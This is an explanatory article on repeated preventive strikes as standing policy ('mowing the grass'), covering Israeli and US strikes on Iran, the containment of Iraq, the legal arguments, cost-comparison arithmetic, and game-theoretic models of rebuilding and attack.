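# Repeated preventive strikes as a standing policy against technology programs that recover

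## What is a standing policy of repeated preventive strikes?

A standing strike policy is a settled intention to attack a rival's weapons or technology program each time the program recovers to a dangerous level, with no plan to end it for good. Israeli strategists call this "mowing the grass". They first used the name for operations against armed groups such as Hamas, and since 2025 officials and analysts have applied it to Israeli and American strikes on Iran. President Donald Trump described one such strike on 1 September 2026, six months into a war with Iran. Earlier attacks had wrecked much of Iran's radar, and American forces had watched as Iran worked to rebuild it. "We waited until it was almost built and then we hit it," he told Fox News, according to *Trump says US strikes target Iranian effort to rebuild radar system* (The Times of Israel, 2026).

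The attacker gains most by bombing a radar just before it is completed, because Iran loses little if the radar is hit in its first week of construction, and a finished radar can help shoot down the attacking aircraft. The attacker must therefore be able to watch the rebuilding and return when it likes. The program's capacity, meaning what it can do at a given moment, drops with each strike and climbs back afterwards. The recovery time is how long the program needs to regain its earlier capacity, and the strike interval is the time between one round of strikes and the next.

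### Prevention, pre-emption and decisive war

In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy defines prevention as the use of force to forestall an adverse shift in the balance of power between two states. Pre-emption means striking first because a state believes an attack on it is imminent. A state that strikes preventively accepts a war now because it expects a worse one later, while a state that pre-empts would rather have no war at all. Governments often describe preventive attacks as pre-emptive, as the Israeli military did when it attacked Iran in June 2025.

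Preventive attacks also range from limited strikes to decisive wars. A limited strike damages a program but leaves in place the government that runs it, as Israel's raids on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007 did. A decisive war aims to end the program permanently, usually by defeating or replacing that government. An example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which US leaders justified largely by fear of an Iraqi nuclear capability.

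A standing strike policy consists of limited strikes, but not every limited strike is part of such a policy. The Begin doctrine, Israel's older policy on hostile states, shows the difference. It dates from Prime Minister Menachem Begin's decision to bomb the Iraqi reactor, and it holds that Israel will not permit states that seek its elimination to develop weapons of mass destruction. *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) interprets the doctrine's objective in Iran as destroying the nuclear program, and calls that a very high bar. The bar is lower for mowing the grass, which only has to keep capacity below some level for the time being.

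A campaign with close to decisive aims can turn out to be another round of strikes, as the United States' 2026 campaign against Iran has so far. It began in February with the aim of destroying Iran's missiles, missile production and navy and ensuring that Iran would never have nuclear weapons, and Trump later claimed regime change as well. By May, Tamir Hayman (2026), in *Operation Roaring Lion*, a paper for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, judged that the regime and the nuclear project both remained essentially unchanged. The Hoover Institution (2026) attributes the lack of a lasting result, in 2025 and again in 2026, to Iran's ability to rebuild quickly.

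### The commitment problem

A state may attack a rival's program because it expects any bargain to break down, even though war harms both sides so much that, in principle, some bargain exists that each would prefer to fighting. A state whose power is growing can promise not to use its greater strength to demand more in ten years, but no court or police force will hold it to that promise, and once it is stronger it will have good reason to reopen the terms. Its rival can foresee this and may prefer to fight now, while it still has the advantage, even if the rising state is sincere. Political scientists call this the commitment problem. Levy, who credits James Fearon and Robert Powell with its formal treatment, counts it among only two or three ways that rational states end up at war. Trump expressed a cruder version in the same call to Fox News, when he dismissed any agreement with Iran as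 not worth the paper it is written on, though he was complaining about bad faith, and the commitment problem can arise without it.

A limited strike holds off the shift in power that prompted it only until the adversary rebuilds. Levy therefore treats the time needed to rebuild as one of the main factors in any decision to strike, along with the adversary's likely response and the chance that the strike works. If the adversary can rebuild within a few years, he writes, the benefit may be too temporary to be worth the risk. A standing strike policy accepts that the benefit is temporary and proposes to renew it with further strikes. Levy's objection still applies, because each strike must be worth its own risk, and the risks accumulate. States have often preferred to live with the shift in power. The United States, for example, did not attack the Soviet or the Chinese nuclear program during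 the Cold War.

### Mowing the grass

The standard account of the Israeli practice is *'Mowing the Grass'* (Efraim Inbar and Eitan Shamir, 2014). Inbar and Shamir argue that Israel faces hostile armed groups in a long conflict with no solution in the foreseeable future. Israel therefore uses force for attrition rather than to reach political goals, which it regards as out of reach. Attrition means destroying rockets, tunnels, commanders and workshops faster than the group can replace them, or at least setting the group back for a while.

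As part of the method, Israel tolerates a good deal of provocation before responding with a large operation. Inbar and Shamir present any deterrence that follows as a hope, and as temporary. The group may hold its fire for a time, giving Israel a period of quiet along the border. Their study, first published online as *Mowing the Grass* (2013), examines four operations: Defensive Shield in the West Bank in 2002, the Lebanon war against Hezbollah in 2006, and two campaigns against Hamas in Gaza, Cast Lead in 2008–2009 and Pillar of Defense in 2012.

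The doctrine is hard to refute on its own terms because the strikes are meant to bring only quiet of uncertain length. Renewed rocket fire is therefore expected, and it is the signal for the next operation. The doctrine is hard to reconcile with an enemy that uses the quiet to prepare a much larger attack, which is why critics point to Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023.

### From armed groups to a state

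Inbar and Shamir set Iran aside as a challenge that "requires separate treatment" because of its nuclear ambitions, as Mona Yacoubian points out in *Why "Mowing the Grass" Won't Work in Iran* (Center for Strategic and International Studies). They also warned in closing that the strategy might become outdated if the armed groups acquired the features of a state or more powerful weapons.

Israeli officials carried it over anyway after the twelve-day war of June 2025. On 9 July, Defense Minister Israel Katz called for an "enforcement plan" to keep Iran from rebuilding what it had lost. *Israel Prepares an Enforcement Strategy to Eliminate the Iranian Threat*, published by the Jerusalem Center for Security and Foreign Affairs, an Israeli research institute, reported that the military was preparing to apply its "War Between the Wars" doctrine inside Iran. Until then, the doctrine had governed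 a campaign of small strikes, mostly in Syria. In Iran, it would mean airstrikes or covert operations against nuclear and missile sites whenever Iran tried to restore them, at a level meant to stay below full-scale war. The institute's analyst, Yoni Ben Menachem, warned that this could lead to cycles of mutual escalation. Full-scale war came within eight months. In May 2026, Ray Takeyh (2026), in *The End of Nuclear Diplomacy*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, described recurring strikes as having replaced negotiation in Israeli thinking.

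The American position is less settled. Trump has spoken of returning for "spot hits" as needed, and the September attack on the radar fits that description. But *Iran races to rebuild missile arsenal* (Ailin Vilches Arguello, 2026) reported that by mid-November his administration was signalling that further strikes were unlikely. An option to strike again, which a president may not use, is less than a standing policy, and Iran has to guess whether it faces the option or the policy.

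A state differs from an armed group first in how it can retaliate. Iran has more than 90 million people and a coast on the Strait of Hormuz, the route for much of the Gulf's oil exports. CSIS's Yacoubian argues that even a badly weakened Iran can disrupt world markets by sending drones against ships in the strait, airports in Dubai or Doha, or Gulf energy plants. A few surviving launchers may be enough to do this, so most of the threat can remain after a campaign destroys most of the arsenal.

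A state also has its own industry and partners with industry. In October 2026 Western officials told Bloomberg that Iran was rebuilding its missile and drone factories and that Russia was reportedly supplying more missiles. Lior Ben Ari (2026) noted in *Iran rebuilds missile and drone factories, replenishes arsenal despite US-Israeli strikes* that the White House disputed the findings. If the report about Russia is right, bombing Iranian factories affects only part of Iran's missile supply.

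Armed groups dig tunnels for concealment, but a state can move whole production lines into mountains. The Stimson Center, another Washington institute, describes Iran building new, deeper nuclear facilities at Natanz and Isfahan just before the 2026 war, and Vilches Arguello reports that Iran has since moved much of its missile and drone production underground. Caleb Larson, in 19FortyFive's *The United States and Israel May Try to "Mow the Grass"* (2026), adds that trained personnel and technical knowledge outlast the buildings, and he expects each round of strikes to face more resilient targets than the last.

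Finally, the state may acquire a weapon that ends the strikes. Yacoubian and Larson think that repeated attacks strengthen the Iranian faction that wants a nuclear bomb, because a bomb is the one thing that might make the next attack too dangerous. Hamas never had that option. This is probably the most serious difference between the two cases, because the policy increases the danger it is meant to contain.

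### The legal dispute

Most international lawyers consider preventive self-defence "legally untenable", the legal scholar Marko Milanovic wrote after Israel's attack of June 2025, as cited by Middle East Eye. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the use of force against another state, and Article 51 makes an exception for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The United States and some other governments also accept force against an imminent attack. The possibility that a rival will become dangerous in a few years is neither an actual nor an imminent attack. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the 1981 raid on the Iraqi reactor. According to Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026), the US position then was that a state may not attack another merely because the other is capable of injuring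 it.

A different defence of repeated strikes is that they all belong to one continuing war. The US Mission to the United Nations (2025) told the Security Council in June 2025 that Israel's attack was the latest stage of an existing armed conflict. It made the same claim for the US campaign in its *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), which cited Iran's expansion of missile production since the previous June. The fullest version is the US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), in which its legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, argued that a state in an ongoing conflict need not show before each attack that an enemy attack is imminent. Lawfare gives the example of a tank far behind the front, which the laws of war allow the enemy to destroy even though it threatens nobody at that moment. To show that the conflict had not ended in 2025,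 Rubinstein relied on a test from the International Committee of the Red Cross, under which efforts to "reform, reorganize or reconstitute" forces count as evidence that a war is continuing.

The reply in Just Security is that Rubinstein conflates two bodies of law. The Red Cross test determines when the Geneva Conventions apply, and its threshold is so low that the capture of one soldier can meet it. Whether a state may resort to force in the first place is a separate question. Russia and Ukraine were already in an armed conflict before February 2022, and that did not make the invasion lawful. Rubinstein also found no declaration that the June 2025 war was over, but Trump had announced its "Official END". The reply seems the stronger argument, but the American theory matters for a standing strike policy. If rebuilding shows that the war never ended, a state that has struck once may strike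 after every repair without a fresh justification, and the target could claim the same freedom to strike back.

### Four quantities

Whether a state can sustain such a policy depends largely on four quantities. The first is the program's recovery time, which determines how often the attacker must strike to keep the program from regaining a dangerous capacity. The second is the cost of each round, including munitions, aircraft and whatever the target's retaliation destroys. The third is the chance that a round escalates into a wider war. The fourth is the chance that a round misses a hidden site, in which case the program may keep growing while the attacker believes it has stopped.

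Small risks add up quickly when a program recovers fast. Suppose, for illustration, that each round of strikes has an independent 5% chance of setting off a wider war. If the program recovers in two years, the attacker needs ten rounds over two decades, and the chance of at least one wider war is about 40%. If it recovers in eight months, the attacker needs thirty rounds, and the chance is nearly 80%.

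In practice, each round of strikes affects the next. A target that has lost its surface plants rebuilds underground, which raises the chance that the next strike will miss. Because part of the rebuilding is then hidden, the program also appears to recover more slowly than it does, and the attacker may strike again too late.

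## When does striking again and again cost less than one war or acceptance?

A government that fears a rival's program can strike it each time it recovers, fight a decisive war to end it, or accept it and live with the danger. A decisive war is expensive, but if it works, the government pays for it only once. Each round of strikes costs far less, but the government has to keep paying for new ones. To compare the options, economists convert costs at different dates into present value, the sum a government would have to set aside today, at interest, to cover them all. The figures that follow are hypothetical.

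Suppose that each round costs C = 10 (billions of dollars, say), that the program takes T = 4 years to recover, and that the yearly discount rate is r = 5%. The round today costs 10. The next one, four years away, costs 8.2 in present value, and those after it cost 6.7 and 5.5. Each round is cheaper than the one before by the same factor, e^(−rT), so even an endless series has a finite total:

total cost = C / (1 − e^(−rT))

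The total cost is about 55 if the program takes four years to recover and about 405 if it takes six months. The total is approximately the average yearly cost, C/T, divided by r, plus half the cost of one round. The yearly cost is 2.5 with a four-year recovery and 20 with a six-month recovery, which accounts for nearly all of the difference between the totals.

If a decisive war would cost 100, repeated strikes cost much less than the war when the program needs four years to recover, and four times as much when it needs six months. The costs are equal at a recovery time of about 2.1 years. If the war would cost 200, the break-even recovery time falls to about one year. The cost of the war has to include the occupation and the chance of failure, since a war that leaves the program able to recover achieves no more than a round of strikes and costs far more.

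Acceptance also carries an expected loss, though it is harder to estimate. If the finished program would bring a 1% chance each year of a disaster with a loss of 500, the expected loss is 5 a year, or 100 in present value. Strikes every four years would then be worthwhile. If the yearly chance is 0.2%, the present value falls to 20 and acceptance is the option with the lowest expected loss. A fivefold change in a small probability is therefore enough to reverse the answer, and people can easily disagree by that much about what a hostile government would do with a nuclear weapon.

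The total also depends heavily on the discount rate. A government might hope that the rival regime will fall, or lose interest in the program, before many more strikes are needed. A 5% chance of this each year has the same effect as adding five percentage points to the discount rate, because the attacker stops striking once the danger has gone. The total for a four-year recovery time then drops from 55 to about 30. This is probably the best argument for using strikes to delay a program, though the same chance also lowers the expected cost of acceptance.

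### Faster recoveries and the risk of a larger war

The formula holds the recovery time constant, but a program's engineers may learn to rebuild faster, for instance by storing spare machinery in tunnels. If each recovery takes a fraction q of the time of the one before, the recovery times are T, qT, q²T and so on, and their total stays below T/(1 − q) however many strikes there are. With T = 4 years and q = 0.7, this limit is 13.3 years. The program needs four years to recover from the first round, then 2.8, then about 2.0, then 1.4. By the seventh round, a little under twelve years after the first, it recovers in less than six months.

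An attacker in this position has to plan for when it will stop striking. If the alternative is still a war costing 100, another round of strikes is worthwhile only while it delays the war by more than the break-even 2.1 years. The lowest-cost plan is then to strike twice and go to war when the program recovers for the second time, after 6.8 years. This costs about 89, compared with 100 for going to war immediately. Striking six times before going to war costs about 99, which saves almost nothing. These totals hold only if the war costs the same whenever it happens. It will cost more if the rival uses the delay to fortify itself, and less if the rival grows poorer and weaker, as Iraq did.

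The formula also leaves out the risk that a round of strikes sets off a major war. If that risk is 5% a round, it reaches about 40% after ten rounds (1 − 0.95^10). If such a war would cost 200, twice as much as a decisive war that the attacker starts at a time of its own choosing, the risk adds an expected cost of 10 to each round, which doubles the cost of a round. With a four-year recovery time, the total rises from 55 to about 110 if the attacker resumes its strikes after the war, or to about 90 if the war ends the series. Since a decisive war costs 100, repeated strikes lose most or all of their advantage over it.

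The table shows how these quantities vary together. Its cost columns exclude the risk of a major war, which is in the last column.

| Recovery time | Rounds in 20 years | Total cost at 5% | Total cost at 10% | Chance of a major war within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 5 | 55 | 30 | 23% |
| 2 years | 10 | 105 | 55 | 40% |
| 1 year | 20 | 205 | 105 | 64% |
| 6 months | 40 | 405 | 205 | 87% |

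Nobody knows the chance of escalation, and a few rounds of strikes without a major war are weak evidence that it is low. If each round has a 5% chance of starting a major war, an attacker will still get through four rounds without one about 81% of the time.

### An enemy as a stock to be culled

So far the attacker has struck at a fixed level of capacity and done nothing between strikes. The economists Keohane and Zeckhauser (2003) asked whether that is sensible in *The Ecology of Terror Defense*, which adapts a model of pollution control to terrorist groups. They treat a group's weapons, money, trained members, know-how and popular support as a single stock of capacity. Left alone, the stock grows at a steady average rate, with random ups and downs. Doubling the stock more than doubles the expected harm.

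The government in their model has two tools. It can cut the stock to a low level in one large operation, and the cost hardly depends on how large the stock was. Keohane and Zeckhauser argue that this is roughly true of military campaigns, since a government has to mobilise forces, build bases and assemble a coalition whether it hits a few camps or many. The government can also slow the stock's growth by seizing arms shipments, cutting off funds or discouraging recruits. It takes the easiest of these measures first, so each further reduction in growth costs more than the last.

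The cheapest policy combines sharp cuts to the group's stock with efforts to slow its growth. The government waits until the stock reaches a trigger level before cutting it, because a small operation has the same fixed cost as a large one but achieves less. Shops that pay a flat delivery charge restock seldom and in bulk for the same reason. Between operations, the government works harder to slow growth as the stock rises, then eases off near the trigger because it will soon destroy whatever the group acquires. Trump's decision to wait until the Iranian radar was almost built follows a similar logic.

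In their worked example, the government cuts the stock from about 500 to 250. Left unchecked, the stock would grow back in a little over three years. The result depends heavily on the growth rate. When growth is slow, the government can mostly hold the stock steady by curbing the inflow, and it needs a large operation only after an unlucky jump in the stock. When growth is three times as fast, it relies almost entirely on periodic large operations. This is because they assume that cancelling all growth costs 40 a week in the slow case and 360 in the fast one, while an operation costs 13,000 in both.

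This result is consistent with the earlier arithmetic, in which fast recovery counted against repeated strikes, because Keohane and Zeckhauser compare culling only with efforts to slow the growth. They give the government no way to end the problem for good or walk away from it. Fast growth makes culling better than slowing the growth, but it also makes the whole effort more expensive. A government that can also choose a decisive war or acceptance may still prefer one of those.

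Some of the assumptions suit armed groups better than state programs. Waiting makes sense because the cost of an operation is nearly fixed. If the rival spreads its work over many deep sites, and each needs its own scarce bombs, the cost rises with the size of the program and waiting becomes less attractive. The worked example also uses a discount rate of about 26% a year, if its time step is a week. Keohane and Zeckhauser call the example's parameters arbitrary. The exact trigger level depends on them, but the lesson that both tools belong together does not.

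The model's most important assumption is that the enemy does not plan ahead. Keohane and Zeckhauser concede that terrorists, unlike natural processes, are strategic, but in their model the stock grows after a cull exactly as it did before. A targeted government can learn what provokes an attack, keep its visible capacity just below that level and hide the rest. It may also rush through the last and most dangerous stage. Or it may decide that rebuilding is pointless, in which case the strikes would be more effective than the model implies. Later models let the rival anticipate the strikes.

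A more burdensome operation raises the trigger level, so the government tolerates more capacity before it acts. Keohane and Zeckhauser count diplomatic sanctions and the work of assembling a coalition among the burdens, and they point out that a terrorist attack can sharply reduce these political burdens. Al-Qaeda was probably about as capable in April 2001 as in October, but by October an American president could far more easily order an invasion of Afghanistan.

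### Iraq between two wars

The United States used both tools against Iraq for twelve years before choosing a decisive war. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council kept Iraq under sanctions and required it to give up, under inspection, its chemical, biological and nuclear programs and its longer-range missiles. American, British and, at first, French aircraft patrolled no-fly zones over the north and south of the country.

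Four episodes of heavier bombing stand out. In January 1993, coalition aircraft and cruise missiles hit air defences and an industrial complex near Baghdad that had been part of the nuclear program. That June, the United States fired cruise missiles at Iraqi intelligence headquarters in reply to a plot to kill former President George H. W. Bush. In September 1996, it struck southern air defences after Iraqi troops entered the Kurdish city of Irbil. In December 1998, the United States and Britain bombed about 100 targets over four days in Operation Desert Fox, after the chief UN inspector reported that Iraq was obstructing his work. American commanders estimated that the operation had set Iraq's missile program back by a year or two. The inspectors had left just before the bombing, and Iraq did not let them return until November 2002.

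Most of this bombing had little to do with keeping a weapons program below some level of capacity. The attacks of June 1993 and September 1996 punished Iraq for other things. *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe 2012) describes limited strikes as part of a policy of containment, used mainly to force Iraq to admit inspectors. Sanctions deprived the regime of money for its army, and forces stationed nearby could respond quickly to any new threat. In Keohane and Zeckhauser's terms, the United States spent most of its effort on slowing the stock's growth and only occasionally culled it.

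The containment of Iraq lasted twelve years, though no one in Washington had planned for it to last that long. Coe writes that the United States expected Iraq's generals to overthrow Saddam Hussein soon after the Gulf War, and adopted containment while it waited. The CIA supported opposition groups, but by 1996 the regime had broken them or driven them out, and by 1999 American officials saw little chance that further attempts would succeed. Containment had seemed a small burden when officials expected Saddam to fall soon, but now they had to consider the burden of continuing it for many more years.

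### What containment cost, and what people thought war would cost

In March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began, the economists Steven Davis, Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel estimated that containing the country would cost about $19 billion a year, with a present value of $380 billion. That total is twenty times the yearly figure, the same as for a permanent yearly cost discounted at 5%, and it already allows for the chance that the regime would fall without a war. They judged that an invasion would cost much less. Coe reports that in a later version of the paper, using only information from before the war, they estimated the cost at $300 billion to $700 billion for containment and $100 billion to $870 billion for war. They also estimated that war would leave most Iraqis better off and more likely to survive than continued containment.

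The $19 billion shows that the simple formula omits a cost. Coe's list of military costs includes forces committed to the region, patrols of the no-fly zones, enforcement of the sanctions and sudden mobilisations whenever Iraqi troops moved. The United States paid for these even in years when it bombed almost nothing. An attacker that wants to be able to strike again must keep watching and keep forces within reach. If this costs K a year, it adds K/r to the total. In the earlier illustration, a readiness cost of only 1 a year would raise the total cost of striking every four years from 55 to 75.

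Part of the case for war rested on risks that nobody could price well. Marginal Revolution's *Economic costs and benefits of the Iraq War* (2006) called the paper serious work but doubted its assumption that Saddam's survival would raise the annual chance of a major terrorist attack by four percentage points. At a 5% discount rate, that assumption adds 80% of the cost of one major attack to the cost of containment, or $160 billion if an attack would cost $200 billion. The doubt seems justified because, according to Coe, American intelligence agencies thought at the time that Iraq was unlikely to give terrorists its weapons unless its own survival was at stake.

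The estimates for war were no firmer. Before the invasion, Nordhaus (2002) estimated in *The Economic Consequences of a War in Iraq* that it would cost the United States between $100 billion and $1.9 trillion over the following decade, depending mainly on how long the fighting and occupation lasted. By the end of 2005, the United States had spent $251 billion on operations in Iraq, and official projections put direct costs at around $500 billion. Bilmes and Stiglitz (2006) argued in *The Economic Costs of the Iraq War* that this figure greatly understated the true cost. Within three years, then, the projected direct cost of the war had passed the $380 billion estimated for containing Iraq indefinitely. The comparison that favoured war in March 2003 had depended on a short and fairly peaceful occupation.

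### Can a costly peace cause a war?

The commitment problem is meant to explain why states fight when a bargain would spare them the damage. Coe objects that peace can also be expensive. Two states that arm against each other, or a state that spends billions every year to contain another, use up wealth without fighting. If such a peace is expected to cost more than a war, no peaceful division can give both sides as much as they expect from fighting, so they will fight.

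He illustrates this with a model of the American confrontation with Iraq. In each period, the United States decides whether to pay for containment, then either attacks or offers a settlement. Iraq can accept the settlement or fight. If it accepts, it may secretly try to build a nuclear weapon, and success would improve its position in every later bargain. Containment makes Iraq less likely to succeed and the United States more likely to notice the attempt.

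A deal in which Iraq gave up the weapon in return for concessions would have cost less than containment or war. Coe argues that Iraq would have cheated on it, because it was unlikely to be caught without intrusive monitoring. By 1991, ten years after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor, Iraq had come close to a nuclear weapon, and neither Western intelligence nor international inspectors had noticed. Even during the inspections that followed, large parts of its weapons programs stayed hidden until their director, a member of Saddam's family, happened to defect. Without a deal it could trust, the United States had to choose between containment and war. In the model, it goes to war if and only if containment costs more.

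On Coe's account, the United States invaded when it did because the cost of containment had risen while the cost of war had fallen. The sanctions impoverished ordinary Iraqis, and people abroad blamed the United States. Saddam used oil contracts to draw France, Russia and China away from the policy, and smuggling through Iraq's neighbours grew. When the Bush administration tried to rebuild support for narrower "smart sanctions", it could not offer those countries enough to replace the trade they would lose. Coe thinks containment remained possible, but the United States would have had to enforce it almost alone.

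Meanwhile, war appeared to be getting cheaper. Twelve years of sanctions had weakened the Iraqi army, and American forces had become much better at precision bombing. Keeping a rival weak through containment lowers the apparent cost of a decisive war, which is a problem for anyone who sees limited pressure as a substitute for war. In the earlier illustration, if that cost falls from 100 to 50, the break-even recovery time rises from 2.1 years to about 4.5, so some strikes that used to look economical no longer do.

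The theory fits the sequence of events well, but it is difficult to test. The cost estimates for containment and war overlap so widely that almost any decision would be consistent with some of them. Coe quotes the economist Alan Krueger's view that such exercises are "little more than educated guessing by other means", and concludes that what mattered was what the people in power believed. He also thinks the attacks of September 2001 were probably necessary for the war, because they made the American public willing to support it. His model explains why leaders with certain beliefs would invade, but it is not evidence that those beliefs were right, and their beliefs about the cost of the war were badly wrong.

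Other scholars focus on the weapons themselves. David Lake's *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* argues that a basic cause of the war was Iraq's inability to promise credibly not to develop weapons of mass destruction or pass them to others. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro agreed in a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, but added that the standard theory treats shifts in power as things that just happen, whereas a government chooses to pursue a weapons program. Coe would answer that Iraq had been unable to make such a promise since 1991 and that containment had dealt with the problem for over a decade, so this inability alone cannot explain a war in 2003. Thies goes further in *Why Containment Works*, arguing that containment was still working and that the United States had no need to invade.

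### Strikes, sanctions and inspections

Evidence from after the invasion supports Thies on the state of the weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and that its ability to restart one had decayed ever since. It found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Saddam had set these programs aside hoping to get the sanctions lifted, and the group believed that he meant to return to them afterwards. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, the nuclear program's recovery time had grown each year, and nobody was trying to rebuild it.

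The strikes of the 1990s explain only a small part of this result. Iraq abandoned its nuclear program in 1991, before any of them, after a major war and under the first inspections. Between then and 2003, the coalition deliberately attacked weapons-related industry with aircraft or missiles on only two of the four occasions, almost six years apart. Attacks that infrequent could hardly have suppressed a determined effort to rebuild.

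Sanctions probably did more, because they restricted money and equipment for the programs and also gave Saddam a reason to leave them alone. The years after Desert Fox are a rough test. From December 1998 to November 2002, Iraq had no inspectors and faced no further campaign on the scale of Desert Fox, although clashes in the no-fly zones continued. Even so, the nuclear program did not return. Iraq was evading some of the sanctions, but they remained in force, and Saddam still wanted to be rid of them. Fear of another attack may also have restrained him, and the record does not clearly separate the two motives.

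Missiles, which the bombers had hit hardest in 1998, are the exception. Within about four years, Iraq had produced the Al Samoud 2, a missile that UN inspectors judged to exceed the permitted range of 150 kilometres. The inspectors began supervising its destruction in March 2003, days before the invasion. UN rules had allowed Iraq to keep its engineers and factories working on shorter-range missiles, which must have made this recovery easier.

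Inspections led to the discovery and destruction of equipment, but unlike bombing or sanctions, they also showed other governments what Iraq no longer had. The information was imperfect, as the late defection showed. By 1998 Iraq was also blocking much of the inspectors' work, so Desert Fox was not the only reason they left. Even so, the United States gave up the information they could still provide in exchange for delaying the missile program by a year or two. Human sources continued to report, wrongly, that Iraq was pursuing a nuclear weapon. In 2002, after nearly four years without inspectors, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq was five to seven years away from a bomb.

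## Why would a rival rebuild what it expects to lose?

Iraq did not rebuild its nuclear program after 1991, but Hamas rebuilt its arsenal after every Israeli operation in Gaza up to 2021. If Israel is sure to bomb whatever Hamas builds, Hamas wastes its money by rebuilding. Israel's behaviour is puzzling too, because an operation kills people, costs money and achieves little if Hamas will replace its losses at once. If both sides understand this, either Hamas ought to stop rebuilding or Israel ought to stop attacking.

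The political scientist Michael Gibilisco offers an answer in *Mowing the Grass*, a 2023 article that shares its title with Inbar and Shamir's study of the Israeli doctrine. In his model, an armed group decides whether to rebuild, knowing that the government may attack again, whereas the enemy in Keohane and Zeckhauser's model grows back after each cull without anticipating the next one.

He builds the model on three features he considers essential to the metaphor. The government sees the group investing before deciding whether to attack, as American forces did with the Iranian radar. The group's capacity lasts until the government spends resources to destroy it. The game has no final round, so a group that has lost everything can always start again.

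### Three equilibria

An equilibrium is a pair of plans in which neither side would gain by changing only its own plan. Gibilisco finds three equilibria when building in every period is too burdensome for the rival to commit to, and attacking in every period is too burdensome for its opponent.

In the deterrence equilibrium, the government would always attack a group with high capacity, so the group never builds and the government never has to attack. In the "rampant-terrorism" equilibrium, the group always builds, and the government never attacks because the group would replace its losses immediately. In the "mowing-the-grass" equilibrium, the group decides at random whether to build in each period and the government decides at random whether to attack, so neither can predict the other's next move.

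The costs of attacking and building can be the same in all three cases, which differ only in what each side expects. Attacking is worthwhile if the government expects the group to stay weak for a while, and building is worthwhile if the group expects to keep what it builds for a while. If the group is certain it will be attacked, it stays weak, which makes attacking it worthwhile. If it expects to be tolerated, it rebuilds at once, which makes attacking it pointless. In the third case, the government can attack just often enough to leave the group undecided about building, while the group builds just often enough to leave the government undecided about attacking.

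The cycles of violence in Gibilisco's model can arise without the more familiar causes, such as punishment for the last attack, leaders' desire for revenge, misjudgment of the other side's strength, or chance events. Both sides see everything that has happened, understand each other's interests and make no mistakes. Each is uncertain only about what the other will do next, and each has reason to keep the other uncertain. For example, a group that knew it wouldn't be attacked until next year would build today.

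### A worked example

The following version simplifies Gibilisco's game to two levels of capacity, low and high. In each period, a group with low capacity can spend k to reach high capacity. The government observes this and, if the group has high capacity, can spend c to return it to low capacity. If capacity is still high after that, the group gains b and the government loses h. Both sides value a gain in the next period at a fraction δ of the same gain now.

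A group that builds only some of the time must find building and doing nothing equally good. Doing nothing is worth zero, so high capacity must be worth exactly what it costs, k. If the government attacks a strong group with probability p, the group keeps its capacity with probability 1 − p. It then gains b now and begins the next period with something worth k, which is worth δk today. This means that k = (1 − p)(b + δk), and therefore:

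p = 1 − k/(b + δk)

The same reasoning applies to the government, which must find attacking and holding back equally good. An attack saves it h in this period and again in each later period until the group rebuilds. If a weak group builds with probability q in each period, the savings have a present value of h/(1 − δ(1 − q)). Setting this equal to the cost of the attack, c, gives:

q = (h/c − (1 − δ))/δ

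If δ = 0.9, b and h are both 1, and k and c are both 4, the government attacks a strong group with a probability of about 13% in each period, and a weak group builds with a probability of about 17%. On average, 12.7 periods pass between attacks, and the group has high capacity in 6.7 of them, or about 53%. The table shows what happens when one of the costs changes.

| Cost of building (k) | Cost of attacking (c) | Chance of attack on a strong group | Chance that a weak group builds | Share of periods with high capacity | Average periods between attacks |
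|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 13% | 17% | 53% | 12.7 |
| 6 | 4 | 6% | 17% | 71% | 21 |
| 2 | 4 | 29% | 17% | 29% | 8.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 13% | 7% | 33% | 20.2 |

Gibilisco reports changes in the same directions for the full model. When building costs more, the government attacks less often and the group spends more time at high capacity. When attacking costs more, the group builds less often and spends less time at high capacity. Either cost increase lengthens the time between attacks.

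The other two equilibria exist at the same costs. Tolerating a strong group forever would cost the government 10 in present value, so a one-time cost of 4 to weaken the group is worthwhile if it then stays weak. If the group rebuilds in the next period, the government has incurred a cost of 4 to avoid a cost of 1, and it does better to leave the group alone.

A government that faces a weak group in the cycling equilibrium expects to lose 6.7 in present value, counting both the harm it suffers and the cost of its attacks. When the cost of an attack rises from 4 to 6, this loss falls to 4.4 because the group builds so much less often.

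### Why making rebuilding dearer can backfire

A government might try to raise the cost of building by closing smuggling tunnels or restricting imports of cement and steel. In the example, raising that cost from 4 to 6 leaves the group just as likely to build, because the formula for q does not contain k, but the government attacks half as often. If it kept attacking at the old rate, building would no longer be worthwhile, the group would stay weak and the government would have nothing to attack. In equilibrium, capacity must last long enough to repay its higher cost. It therefore survives for 15 periods on average instead of about 7, and the group is strong more of the time.

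Similarly, in simple models of policing, a heavier fine for speeding leads the police to patrol less, and drivers speed as much as before.

The effect reverses if the cost of building rises far enough. At a cost of 9, the group has high capacity in about 94% of periods, but above 10 it would not build even if the government never attacked. In this model, a blockade that makes rockets expensive but still worth having may therefore do more harm than no blockade.

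Making rebuilding more expensive also helps if the government can commit to a fixed rate of attack. At the original 13%, high capacity is worth only 4 to the group, so the group will not pay 6 to rebuild. A standing strike policy might provide this commitment, but the government would have to follow it even in years when an attack was unpopular or the threat looked small.

The group also has to notice that attacks have become rarer before it can take advantage of the change, so a blockade could work for some years while the group still expects the old rate of attack. The result also depends on each side being exactly indifferent between its options, which real governments seldom are. A prime minister who orders an operation whenever rockets reach Tel Aviv is following a rule, and the group can plan around it. The model is not a reliable forecast of what a blockade will do, but it does give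 a reason to doubt that raising the group's costs must reduce its strength.

### The peace-making dilemma

Gibilisco calibrates his model to a time series of rockets fired from Gaza, choosing its costs and benefits so that its behaviour resembles the historical record. He then changes one side's incentives at a time to see how the long-run pattern of the conflict would respond.

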